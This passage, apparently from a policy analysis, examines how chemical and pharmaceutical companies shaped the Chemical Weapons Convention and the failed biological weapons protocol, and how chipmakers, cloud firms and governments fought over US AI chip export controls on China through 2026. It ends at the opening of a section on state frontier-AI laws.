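Oil refineries, breweries and makers of plastics and explosives are exempt. Other companies above the thresholds send their government a declaration every year. On the American form for the last category, companies reported where the plant was and roughly how much it made, but not which chemicals.

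In a routine inspection, a team checks that the declaration is accurate and that the plant is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. The company can help negotiate an agreement in advance about what the team may see. The Commerce Department expected about 40 routine inspections of American commercial plants a year. The treaty allows at most 20 a year in any country at plants that make only Schedule 3 or unscheduled chemicals. Each of the roughly 1,900 such American plants therefore had about a 1 per cent chance of a visit each year.

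A challenge inspection follows an accusation:

1. A member that suspects a violation asks for an inspection in another member's territory. The site can be one that the accused country never declared.
2. The accuser can wait until 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country to name the exact site.
3. The 41 governments on the OPCW's Executive Council have 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes 31 votes.
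4. The inspectors and the host country negotiate how much of the site the team may see.

Negotiators call the last step managed access. Tucker (1998) explains in *Strengthening the BWC* that a company may switch off computers, lock up documents, cover equipment and specify where inspectors take samples. In return, it has to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern some other way. For example, a company that covers a reactor's control panel might let inspectors test what comes out of the reactor.

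### Why chemical makers wanted the treaty

American chemical companies later opposed chemical weapons, but in the 1960s they lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 ban on using gas in war, and promoted more spending on chemical warfare. Their reputation then suffered badly from toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the Bhopal disaster, and Agent Orange, a herbicide contaminated with dioxin that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. In 1984 seven manufacturers of Agent Orange agreed to pay $180 million to settle veterans' claims. By 1990, when the army needed an ingredient for new nerve-gas shells, Occidental Chemical refused to sell it.

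In 1978 the American delegation to the treaty talks invited the Chemical Manufacturers Association to advise it, and Tucker thinks the years of cooperation that followed built trust on both sides. Companies still worried about trade secrets. In January 1989 Will Carpenter of Monsanto, one of the industry's main representatives, warned that a good treaty would mean "significant losses of information that we consider confidential".

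The association helped write the rules on managed access and confidentiality. It also tested the procedures in seven full inspections at chemical plants, according to *Industry, business support CWC* (1997) by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Frederick Webber, the association's president, told the Senate hearing that the finished text gave companies the protection they needed.

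Companies could also lose sales if the United States stayed out. Members have to restrict trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. American negotiators had insisted on this penalty to pressure countries that refused to join, and it would apply to American exporters if the Senate voted no. *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, another White House fact sheet, warns that the restrictions could put $600 million a year in sales at risk.

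The figure looked weaker after the hearing. Webber admitted that it covered imports as well as exports, and put it at $500 million to $600 million. Jesse Helms, the committee's Republican chairman and a leading opponent of the treaty, said the association had recently estimated lost sales at no more than $227 million. He added that exports of one pesticide, Amiton, made up more than half of the new figure and went mostly to countries that had not ratified the treaty either. Webber promised an analysis, but it was not ready when the committee printed its record.

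Even $600 million would have been only 1 per cent of the industry's $60 billion in exports. Webber argued more convincingly that foreign customers might come to see American companies as unreliable suppliers. Germany had already announced new restrictions on chemical trade with non-members. Some companies also hoped the treaty would eventually lead to looser export controls, which made the treaty's critics suspicious.

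The threat to trade helps explain why the association lobbied so hard in 1997, but not why companies began advising the negotiators almost twenty years earlier, or why Occidental turned down the army's business. Concern about reputation better explains those decisions. An industry that sold its products to farmers, hospitals and households had little to gain from poison gas and a lot to lose from another scandal.

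### Large and small companies at the Senate hearing

Helms said that the Chemical Manufacturers Association had only 191 members, while the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000. The treaty's supporters put the number of affected businesses at about 2,000. Helms also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee a week earlier that big companies cope with regulation much better than small ones, so regulation can keep small competitors out. On this view, the large companies supported the treaty partly because it raised their rivals' costs.

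The best witness for this side was Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company with about 200 employees. He thought the paperwork would be manageable. An inspection might cost the company $50,000, but he worried much more that an inspector watching a reactor would learn its temperature, pressure, ingredients and catalyst. Major companies make bulk chemicals by methods that anyone can license, and they compete on scale and location. Dixie made small batches by methods it had developed itself, and could not stay in business if competitors learned them.

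His worry about secrets was reasonable, but the expense of inspection was unlikely to put a company like Dixie at a serious disadvantage. With a 1 per cent chance of a visit each year, a $50,000 inspection would cost it an average of $500 a year. Plants that made only unscheduled chemicals also faced no routine inspections for the first three years.

Some opponents had misunderstood the treaty. Wayne Spears, who owned a plastic pipe-fittings company with 1,100 employees, said it would be irresponsible to expand until he knew how the treaty would affect him. But his company used chemicals rather than producing them, so it would not face routine inspections. Any site could in theory face a challenge inspection, but the government expected very few at commercial plants.

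The companies did not divide neatly by size. A third of the association's members had annual sales of less than $100 million. *Business backs the CWC*, by the White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention, reports that a separate association of 260 mostly small chemical makers also supported the treaty. One Sterling Chemicals executive signed the larger association's letter of support, while another wrote to Helms about "serious misgivings" over trade secrets and the cost of preparing for an inspection, which he put at $200,000 or more.

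On 24 April 1997 the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds majority it needed. Tucker calls the industry's endorsement crucial, and given the small margin, he may well be right. But the treaty also required little sacrifice from the American military, because Congress had already ordered it in 1985 to destroy its old stockpile of chemical weapons. The treaty also had the backing of two Republican presidents, Ronald Reagan, who proposed it, and George H. W. Bush, who signed it.

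Congress added more protections in 1998. The president can refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, and inspectors cannot take samples out of the country. These protections may have reassured companies, but they also gave other governments an excuse to impose similar limits. Kathleen Bailey, a weapons expert at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had said at the hearing that an American company could demand a search warrant before a challenge inspection. She expected other countries to cite this when they wanted to keep inspectors out.

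The treaty has been better at eliminating old stockpiles than at preventing new attacks. In July 2023 the OPCW confirmed that members had destroyed all their declared chemical weapons. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013. In the treaty's first 25 years, no member asked for a challenge inspection, the procedure that most worried American companies.

### What drug companies feared

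In 1994 members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate a protocol, an additional agreement to help enforce the ban. Talks began in Geneva in January 1995. Under the drafts, governments would declare places such as vaccine plants and laboratories that worked on defences against germ weapons. Inspectors could investigate accusations, and some governments also wanted them to make random visits to declared sites.

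The main association of American drug companies, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), had urged the Senate to approve the chemical treaty, so the industry was not against arms control in general. The treaty probably put a fairly small burden on PhRMA's members, since it exempted organic chemicals made by biological processes. The biological protocol, however, would have made drug companies one of the main industries under inspection.

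Drug companies also had more valuable secrets. Tucker cites a value of more than $1 billion for the DNA sequences in the engineered microbe that makes human insulin. Someone who stole a few living cells could grow more of them, which is not possible with a chemical sample.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each inspection has a one-in-1,000 chance of exposing a plant's most valuable secret. A bulk chemical maker with a process worth $5 million loses $5,000 on average, so it is better off accepting inspection if it would lose $50,000 in exports by staying outside the treaty. A drug company with a $1 billion secret loses $1 million on average. Managed access that removed nine-tenths of the risk would still leave an average loss of $100,000, and the company would lose no exports by staying outside. It is therefore better off outside unless joining brings some other benefit, such as a better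 reputation or less danger from germ weapons.

A false accusation could also frighten a drug company's customers. In 1992, after American and British officials pressed Moscow about its secret weapons programme, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Russian officials kept the visitors out of suspicious areas. In February 1994 a Russian team visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana. The State Department coordinated the visit badly, which left the drug industry warier of foreign inspectors.

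Bailey told the Senate about what was probably the same visit, though she did not name the company. She said the Russians walked out of an American drug plant and told reporters, in Russian, that the company was involved in making biological weapons. The American press did not pick up the story. Biden replied that a multinational team would be much less likely to make a retaliatory accusation than one sent by a single rival. But one of the drug industry's early experiences of inspection was this exchange between governments that distrusted each other, whereas chemical makers had learned about inspection from trials they helped to run.

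### The industry's conditions

PhRMA accepted inspections to investigate a specific accusation, but it opposed other visits to declared plants. It thought these visits were unlikely to catch violators and would put secrets and reputations at risk. It also wanted to reverse the chemical treaty's voting rule, so that a challenge inspection could start only if three-quarters of the governing council approved it.

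Under the chemical rule, an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote against it. PhRMA's rule would require 31 votes in favor, so 11 governments could stop an inspection by withholding their votes. An innocent company would be much safer from harassment, but a guilty government with a seat on the council would need only ten others to withhold theirs.

The association also asked that the inspected company have the final say over what was confidential. This was a sensible way to protect honest businesses, since a company usually knows best which of its information is valuable. However, a plant hiding a weapons programme could have used the same right to keep inspectors away from the evidence.

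By August 2000 PhRMA had agreed on several points with the Federation of American Scientists, a group that wanted a strong protocol. *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, by Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, had contributors from both groups. Both groups supported yearly declarations and challenge investigations, and wanted American law to let site managers decide about managed access. They still disagreed about visits that did not follow an accusation, which the scientists thought were essential and the industry thought were too risky.

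The federal government did much less to win over drug companies than it had done to win over chemical makers. According to Tucker, White House staff largely excluded the industry from the negotiations. The agencies also spent three years arguing among themselves. The Defense, Energy and Commerce departments wanted fairly limited inspections, and the National Security Council wanted stronger ones. In January 1998, during a confrontation with Iraq over its weapons programmes, senior officials agreed on a compromise that ruled out random visits, without consulting PhRMA.

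The protocol also lacked an attractive club benefit for companies. India proposed letting members buy controlled microbes and equipment from one another by filling out a certificate that named the user. Only non-members and proven violators would face restrictions. Western governments rejected the idea because they already restricted sales to countries they suspected of making germ weapons, and some of those countries belonged to the convention. Free trade among members could have made joining more attractive, but it would also have helped the governments inspectors most needed to watch.

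### Did the drug industry kill the protocol?

On 25 July 2001 Donald Mahley, the American negotiator, announced in Geneva that the United States could not support the draft. The talks required consensus, so his announcement effectively ended them. European governments also saw problems in the text but thought it would do more good than harm.

Some critics blamed the drug industry for the decision. In *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley calls this incorrect. He says all the relevant agencies concluded that the protocol would not improve their ability to detect violations and would endanger military and commercial secrets. He acknowledges that the cost to drug companies was one factor.

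Mahley, as a negotiator, had reason to deny that lobbyists determined his government's policy, but other evidence supports much of what he said. The United States had maintained since 1991 that nobody could reliably verify compliance with the biological convention, and Mahley had raised many of the same objections under President Clinton. PhRMA also accepted some measures that the government found inadequate or dangerous, so PhRMA's published position did not require the United States to abandon the whole draft.

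The Defense Department and the CIA had their own reasons to avoid inspection. In September 2001, about six weeks after the rejection, *The New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. The Pentagon had built a small germ factory from commercially available equipment and planned to make a more dangerous strain of anthrax. Officials described this as defensive research, but other governments might have called it a violation of the convention. Declarations and visits would have made such projects harder to keep secret.

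Drug companies did not make the final decision, but they helped create one of the government's reasons for rejecting the agreement. They pressed for strong managed access and fewer visits, which would have made it harder for inspectors to find violations. American officials could then argue that the protocol was too weak to be worth its risks.

The government deserves most of the blame, or most of the credit if the protocol was as bad as Mahley thought. Industries normally try to limit inspections of their plants. Officials were responsible for deciding whether the security benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and they had not gathered enough evidence to do this well. A 1999 law required the executive branch to study the value of on-site inspections, including through trials. It had not done so by 2004, according to *Resuscitating the Bioweapons Ban*, a report that the Washington think tank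 CSIS produced that year with drug industry experts.

Nobody can know whether the Bush administration would have accepted the protocol if drug companies had lobbied for it. Their support might have mattered in a close Senate vote, as the chemical makers' probably did in 1997. But the president backed the chemical treaty, and it required the military to do little it was not already doing. With the biological protocol, the companies and important parts of the government both preferred to keep inspectors out.

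### Is biology harder to verify?

Germ weapons are harder to detect than chemical weapons. An army needs tonnes of mustard gas or sarin, but Tucker estimates that a few kilograms of dried anthrax bacteria could make an effective weapon. A 50-litre fermenter could produce that much in weeks. A one-tonne threshold, like that for most Schedule 2 chemicals, would be 200 times larger than a 5-kilogram batch of anthrax. A government could also make germs when it wanted them, leaving no large stockpile for inspectors to find.

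The equipment is equally ambiguous, because similar fermenters make vaccines, beer and yoghurt. Even a dangerous substance may have a medical purpose. To make a vaccine against botulinum toxin, a company first produces a large amount of the toxin and then treats it with formaldehyde to make it harmless. Before that treatment, the vaccine plant has the same substance as a weapons plant. The biological convention therefore bans microbes and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, instead of relying on a fixed list.

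Inspectors can still learn a lot from records. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq found that the government could not account for 17 tonnes of imported material for growing bacteria. This was strong evidence of a large weapons programme, even though the inspectors had not found any filled germ bombs. But these inspectors had much more power than any government would accept in an ordinary treaty, because the Security Council had imposed the inspections on a defeated country.

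The industry experts who worked with CSIS doubted the claim that nobody could verify compliance with the biological convention. They designed a five-day trial inspection of a drug plant. Inspectors would tour the site, look through its collection of microbes, take one sample of the final product, read documents and interview staff. They would then compare the results to see whether the plant made scientific and financial sense. A company that bought far more growth material than its sales required would have to explain why. Companies could black out confidential information unrelated to the convention.

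Carpenter, who had represented the chemical industry in its own trials and negotiations, was one of the experts. Their plan is good evidence that some people with long experience of drug manufacturing thought inspection could work, but it does not show that inspectors would catch a skilled cheat. Governments would need trial inspections to find out how often inspectors missed a hidden programme or accused an innocent company. Even excellent inspections of commercial plants would do little to find an undeclared laboratory.

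Inspection posed greater technical problems in biology than in chemistry, but that alone cannot explain why the United States accepted the chemical system and rejected the biological one. At the 1997 hearing, the publisher Steve Forbes objected that someone could make chemical weapons in a basement or a bathtub. The Senate approved the chemical treaty anyway, because enough senators thought limited inspections were better than none. The chemical industry also expected to benefit from the treaty, and the military had less to hide in chemistry than in biology.

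In late 2026 the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectorate and no binding inspection agreement. In December 2022 its members set up a working group to consider compliance, verification, scientific advice and international cooperation. They hoped to finish by the end of 2025 but did not, and the next review conference is due by 2027. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would work or who would be inspected. Members still decide by consensus, so a single government could block a new protocol, as the United States did in 2001.

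## Advanced chips: export controls and the firms that pay for them

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that produce them, to limit the computing power available to China's military and AI developers. China is one of the largest markets for the companies that make these products. Unlike the drug companies, which resisted inspection to protect their secrets, these companies have lost sales. The controls also don't create a new market for them, whereas the Montreal Protocol created one for DuPont, and they have spent much of the past four years trying to loosen the controls.

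### Why governments can control chips

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can supply them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and its main American competitor is AMD. Both rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their most advanced chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines to print the finest patterns on silicon. ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that makes these machines, according to IBTimes Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026), and it shipped just 48 of them in 2025 (Caixin Global, 2026). A government with power over any of these companies can restrict the supply to a whole country, which would be much harder to do with the fermenters that can grow anthrax.

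During the Cold War, the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris that lasted until 1994. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods by consensus, and each government policed its own companies. Western Europe traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did, so its governments usually wanted shorter lists. In 1987 the public learned that Toshiba Machine of Japan had sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, and that the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg had supplied the computer controls. CoCom had no penalties of its own, but Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years and barred its parent company from most federal contracts. Japan also tightened its export law, probably more to protect its American sales than out of loyalty to CoCom.

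### Bringing in the Netherlands and Japan

The rules of October 2022 covered the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just below the limits. A year later Washington tightened the rules to cover those chips too, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules*. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that it could still sell in China.

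Controlling equipment was harder because the United States did not make all of it. If only American toolmakers had to stop selling to China, ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could take some of their customers, much as European companies had gained from the American aerosol ban. The Dutch government had already stopped ASML from sending EUV machines to China in 2019, under American pressure. In January 2023 the three governments reached a wider agreement, which they did not publish. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands soon restricted exports of some of ASML's deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which are one step less advanced than EUV.

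Washington could make a strong threat to restrict ASML's machines itself. Segye Ilbo's *美 제재 중인데… ASML은 어떻게 중국 매출을 2배로 불렸을까* (2026), a Korean article, points out that the United States has a basis for doing so because the machines contain American parts and technology. When the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan because they had controls of their own. Both governments could therefore keep some say over their companies' exports by cooperating. This threat works like the threatened ban in the two-company example.

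The long negotiations gave Chinese chipmakers time to stock up. According to Caixin Global, China's share of ASML's revenue rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, and was 36 per cent for all of 2024. In the spring of 2024, nearly half of Tokyo Electron's sales were in China. Many of the machines sold to China were models that the rules still allowed. Segye Ilbo published an estimate that Chinese factories had acquired 343 immersion machines, the more capable type of DUV machine, by early 2026.

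Nvidia's filings show how much business it had at risk. The figures below come from a copy of its annual report, edgar.tools' *Segment Information*. They count sales by where the customer is headquartered, so they can include chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

| Financial year ending in January | Revenue from China ($ billion) | Total revenue ($ billion) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
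| 2024 | 12.3 | 60.9 | 20% |
| 2025 | 25.0 | 130.5 | 19% |
| 2026 | 19.7 | 215.9 | 9% |

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for chips and supplies it no longer expected to use, and could not ship another $2.5 billion of orders that quarter (Nvidia 2025). But its total revenue rose by about two-thirds over the year. ASML's total sales rose by 15.6 per cent in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*, although its sales to China fell.

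Worldwide demand for AI chips thus made up for the losses without anyone arranging a side payment. The companies would probably fight the controls much harder if demand elsewhere fell. They also worry about the long run. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has complained for years that the controls will help Chinese competitors grow and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025).

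### The fight over the GAIN AI Act

In 2025 the shortage of chips set Nvidia against some of its largest customers. U.S. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, were among the sponsors of the *Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025*, or GAIN AI Act. Before exporting advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern", a company would have to certify that American buyers had priority. Those buyers would have 15 days to decide whether they wanted the chips, according to MeriTalk. The Senate included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, which it passed in October.

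| Party | Position | Probable stake |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Amazon | For | More chips at home, and fewer licences for their data centres abroad |
| Anthropic, an AI developer | For | Better access to chips than its Chinese competitors, and concern about national security |
| China hawks in Congress | For | Less computing power for China's military |
| Nvidia and the chip industry's trade association | Against | Sales to China, and freedom to choose their customers |
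| White House | Against | Wider use of American technology abroad, and its own chip deals with China |

Microsoft supported the bill openly, and officials in Amazon's cloud business privately told Senate staff that they did too, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China*. The article also lists Anthropic as a supporter and says that Google and Meta had taken no position. Reuters could not verify the report at the time, but Bloomberg later also described Microsoft and Amazon as supporters.

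Microsoft and Amazon had a second reason to support the bill. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia’s China chip exports* (2025) explains that the bill would have let "trusted entities" export chips without individual licences, making it easier to equip data centres overseas. Anthropic's security and commercial motives are harder to separate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has campaigned for chip controls on security grounds, but the company also competes with Chinese developers and needs large numbers of chips.

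A shortage can make export controls valuable to American buyers. Suppose a company can make 100,000 chips a year, and American buyers would take all of them at $30,000 each. If Chinese buyers can bid too, they get 20,000 chips and the price rises to $33,000. The chipmaker earns an extra $300 million. The American buyers pay $240 million more for the 80,000 chips they still get, and go without the other 20,000. If only a few large cloud companies buy most of the chips, they have enough at stake to lobby against their own supplier.

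Whether there was a shortage therefore became a central question. Nvidia said it could supply its American customers, but Huang had told investors that August, "Everything's sold out." Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a campaign group, and the conservative think tank American Compass quoted him in a joint letter. They argued that if Nvidia had enough chips for everyone, it could supply American buyers and then export as before.

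Neuffer (2025), who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, had a reasonable answer to this. He wrote that a single American could hold up an export indefinitely by expressing interest in the chips, and that the normal time to make a chip might count as a backlog. The 15-day limit in the later version seems to address part of his objection. He also thought the bill would restrict sales to more than 140 additional countries, but Americans for Responsible Innovation said it would not affect American allies. The stated purpose of the November bill mentions only countries of concern, which supports the group's reading of that version.

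The Act was a poor fit for its security purpose. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the Act would cover older chips designed to comply with earlier controls. A more serious problem may be that the Act could also restrict too little. If American buyers had all the chips they wanted, it would no longer block exports to China, even of chips that could help the Chinese army. The cloud companies gained from having first choice of the chips, so their interests matched the hawks' only while chips were scarce.

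The White House's opposition was probably decisive. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reports that David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, led the effort against the Act, and that officials called leading members of Congress to ask them to oppose it. The administration feared that the Act would conflict with its strategy of selling American technology around the world and with its recent deals over sales to China. In December, congressional leaders left the Act out of the final defence bill. The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill* reports that Huang, who had just met Trump and several lawmakers in Washington, called this decision "wise". Banks later accused Nvidia of spending $5 million on lobbying against the Act.

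Olson's theory explains why two small groups of very large companies organised over the Act, but it doesn't predict which would win. Nvidia had more at stake in the Act than its customers, who may have been reluctant to attack a supplier they depended on. Amazon's decision to lobby in private is consistent with that reluctance.

### Selling to China for a share of the revenue

While Congress considered the GAIN AI Act, Trump was already loosening the controls. In July 2025 Nvidia said it would get licences to sell the H20 in China, and in August Trump confirmed that the company would pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. In December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a much better chip but still about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. This time the government would take 25 per cent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced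 AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026). The government planned to collect the money as a tariff when the chips passed through the United States on their way to China.

These payments gave the government a reason to approve more sales without making the chips less useful to an army. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the other conditions in the formal rule of January 2026. Independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers. Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American buyers, or exceed half the number of chips sold for use in the United States. The administration had therefore adopted a mild version of the priority for American buyers that it had opposed weeks earlier, but it gave them no right to claim the chips.

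Beijing then proved to be the main obstacle. Chinese officials had already discouraged companies from buying the H20. They told some companies they would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research, and considered requiring buyers to purchase a certain share of Chinese chips as well. According to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*, they also reportedly feared that the H200s had hidden vulnerabilities, partly because the chips had to pass through the United States.

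By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for buyers with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the companies had asked to sell. These figures come from congressional records described in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). None had shipped by then. In July an American official testified that H200 shipments had begun but were "minimal", AsiaOne reported.

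Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the three months to late October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. About 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong at the time, and Beijing had not yet allowed them into mainland China.

### Smuggling, rented computing power and the 2026 bills

Chinese companies could use Nvidia's chips without importing them by renting computing power over the internet from data centres in Malaysia or Singapore, which could buy the chips without a licence until November 2026. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites estimates by the think tank IFP that rented chips abroad supplied 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22 per cent. If these estimates are roughly right, nearly half of China's AI computing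 power came from chips that the controls failed to keep from Chinese users.

Verification was weak for most of this time. In 2025 the Commerce Department had only eight export-control officers around the world to check where chips had gone. One of them visited a warehouse in South-East Asia that December and, according to an indictment, saw dummy servers bearing stickers peeled from the real ones. The company had allegedly sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. The department expects to have 20 such officers by the end of 2026.

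A scandal then weakened Nvidia's position in Washington. Huang admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that American officials were investigating for diverting chips to China. Officials also suspected her of being a Chinese intelligence asset, which Beijing denied. Huang resigned on 12 November, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump intervened, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

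On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to limit remote access to US AI chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply a data centre in any country if it would give Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. They also need one to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States and meets reporting requirements. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

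American cloud companies could gain from this rule, much as they would have from the GAIN AI Act. Data centres in South-East Asia that lose Chinese customers will need new ones, and some may cut prices to attract them. Nvidia may not lose much. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, but Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive at the time, said total revenue would not be affected because there was unmet demand elsewhere. Campaigners made a similar argument in 2025, when Nvidia was denying that its chips were scarce.

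Congress was also close to writing tighter controls into law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that by 4 December lawmakers had cleared three bills for the annual defence package, which had not yet passed:

- **AI Overwatch Act.** It would block sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell generation of chips to China for at least 18 months, and includes provisions against remote access.
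- **Chip Security Act.** It would require a way to track the location of advanced chips sent abroad, or to monitor the stock of them.
- **Match Act.** It would make American officials negotiate tighter equipment controls with allies and then impose them on foreign companies directly.

Nvidia opposed mandatory location tracking even though it had built software that could do it. At the end of November, after the scandal, the company said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to use such software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought older chips needed no further limits. But putting controls into law would make it harder for the current president or a later one to trade them away in a deal with Beijing.

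China has responded with its own controls. In 2023 it began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In 2025 it restricted exports of several rare earths, then suspended some of those limits as part of a truce with Washington. When Nvidia bought the networking firm Mellanox, it promised to keep supplying China. Chinese antitrust regulators have since made a preliminary finding against the company, objecting that it was selling weaker products there to comply with American law. Companies such as Nvidia may therefore be penalised by one government for obeying the other. After the remote-access rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

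### Do the controls slow China or speed it up?

Export controls could reduce China's supply of computing power at first and increase it later. Suppose that, without controls, China would import 1,000 units of computing power a year and make another 200, with domestic output growing by 20 per cent a year. Controls cut imports to 400 but raise domestic growth to 50 per cent. In the first year, China gets 600 units instead of 1,200. It continues to get less than it would have without controls until the sixth year, when it gets about 1,920 instead of 1,500. If the controls raised domestic growth only to 30 per cent, catching up would take until the ninth year. The case for controls depends on how much they stimulate Chinese production and how valuable a few years' lead in AI is.

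The best evidence that the controls have slowed China is the effort Chinese companies make to get around them. These companies would have little reason to pay smugglers or rent chips in Malaysia if they could buy enough good ones at home. Researchers in both countries estimate that American AI models lead Chinese ones by about six months, but nobody can measure how much of that lead comes from the controls.

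China's chip industry has also advanced. Huawei, its leading designer of AI chips, improved its products after the first controls. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026), an article on a German investors' site, reports that Huawei has announced its next chip will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. The announcement is weak evidence that Huawei can make the chip in large numbers.

The growth in China's chip exports is weaker evidence than it seems. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that the value of these exports rose by 103.9 per cent in the first eight months of 2026. But the average price rose by 95.8 per cent, so the number of chips exported grew by only about 4 per cent. The figures also cover all chips, most of which have little to do with training AI.

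Supporters and opponents of export controls can both cite ASML's executives. In October 2026 Roger Dassen, the finance chief, said the Match Act would be counterproductive because it would speed up China's development of rival machines. In the same round of results, chief executive Christophe Fouquet agreed that losing access would increase Chinese companies' motivation, but said they still had "a very, very long way to go", according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). The two statements are compatible, but ASML has reason both to warn politicians about Chinese competition and to reassure investors about it.

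Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens the argument that selling China more chips would slow its domestic industry. Many Chinese companies wanted the H200, but the government restricted imports to protect demand for Chinese chips. China was also subsidising its chipmakers long before the 2022 controls. The controls have probably strengthened that policy and given Chinese chipmakers more customers, but relaxing them is unlikely to make Beijing abandon it.

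### A regime without the restricted country

China has never accepted the controls. It is worse off because of them, has received no compensation, and gains whenever one of its companies evades them. Neither the participation condition nor the compliance condition therefore holds for the country they target. As a result, the controls depend much more than the Montreal Protocol did on force, meaning legal penalties and the threat of losing American business.

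Among the supplier countries, the controls look more like a regime. The Dutch and Japanese governments run their own licensing systems and have security reasons to cooperate, but they also want to protect ASML and Tokyo Electron. Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, has told American officials that protecting his country's chip industry is in everyone's interest. This pressure may have had some effect. Lawmakers narrowed the Match Act after industry objections. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the version cleared in December would allow it with American permission. Such concessions make it easier for allies to accept the controls, though the United States could still act without its allies.

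Interests do more to explain why the controls changed than why they were introduced. The United States imposed them in 2022 for security reasons, although several of its most valuable companies stood to lose. Nvidia's lobbying and the president's wish for deals then helped loosen them, and American companies found ways to profit from some of the restrictions that remained. The sudden change in late 2026 owed much to a scandal, which no theory of interest coalitions would have predicted.

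A country can usually buy a reactor from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group if it accepts inspections, but China has no comparable way to qualify for Nvidia's best chips. The January 2026 rule offered a limited way to qualify for the H200, with tests and checks on buyers. Washington could offer better chips in return for stronger verification, perhaps as part of its talks with Beijing on AI. For this to work, Washington would have to trust the inspections, and Beijing would have to want American chips more than it wants to replace them.

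## US state laws on frontier AI: who backed them and who fought them

Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act partly because Nvidia would have borne most of its cost. State AI safety laws instead put the cost on frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Google, Meta and OpenAI objected to the first major bill, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. A year later the large developers accepted a weaker version. By 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were backing further state rules, even though OpenAI's president was helping to fund a campaign against the author of one such law.

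### SB 1047 and the split among developers

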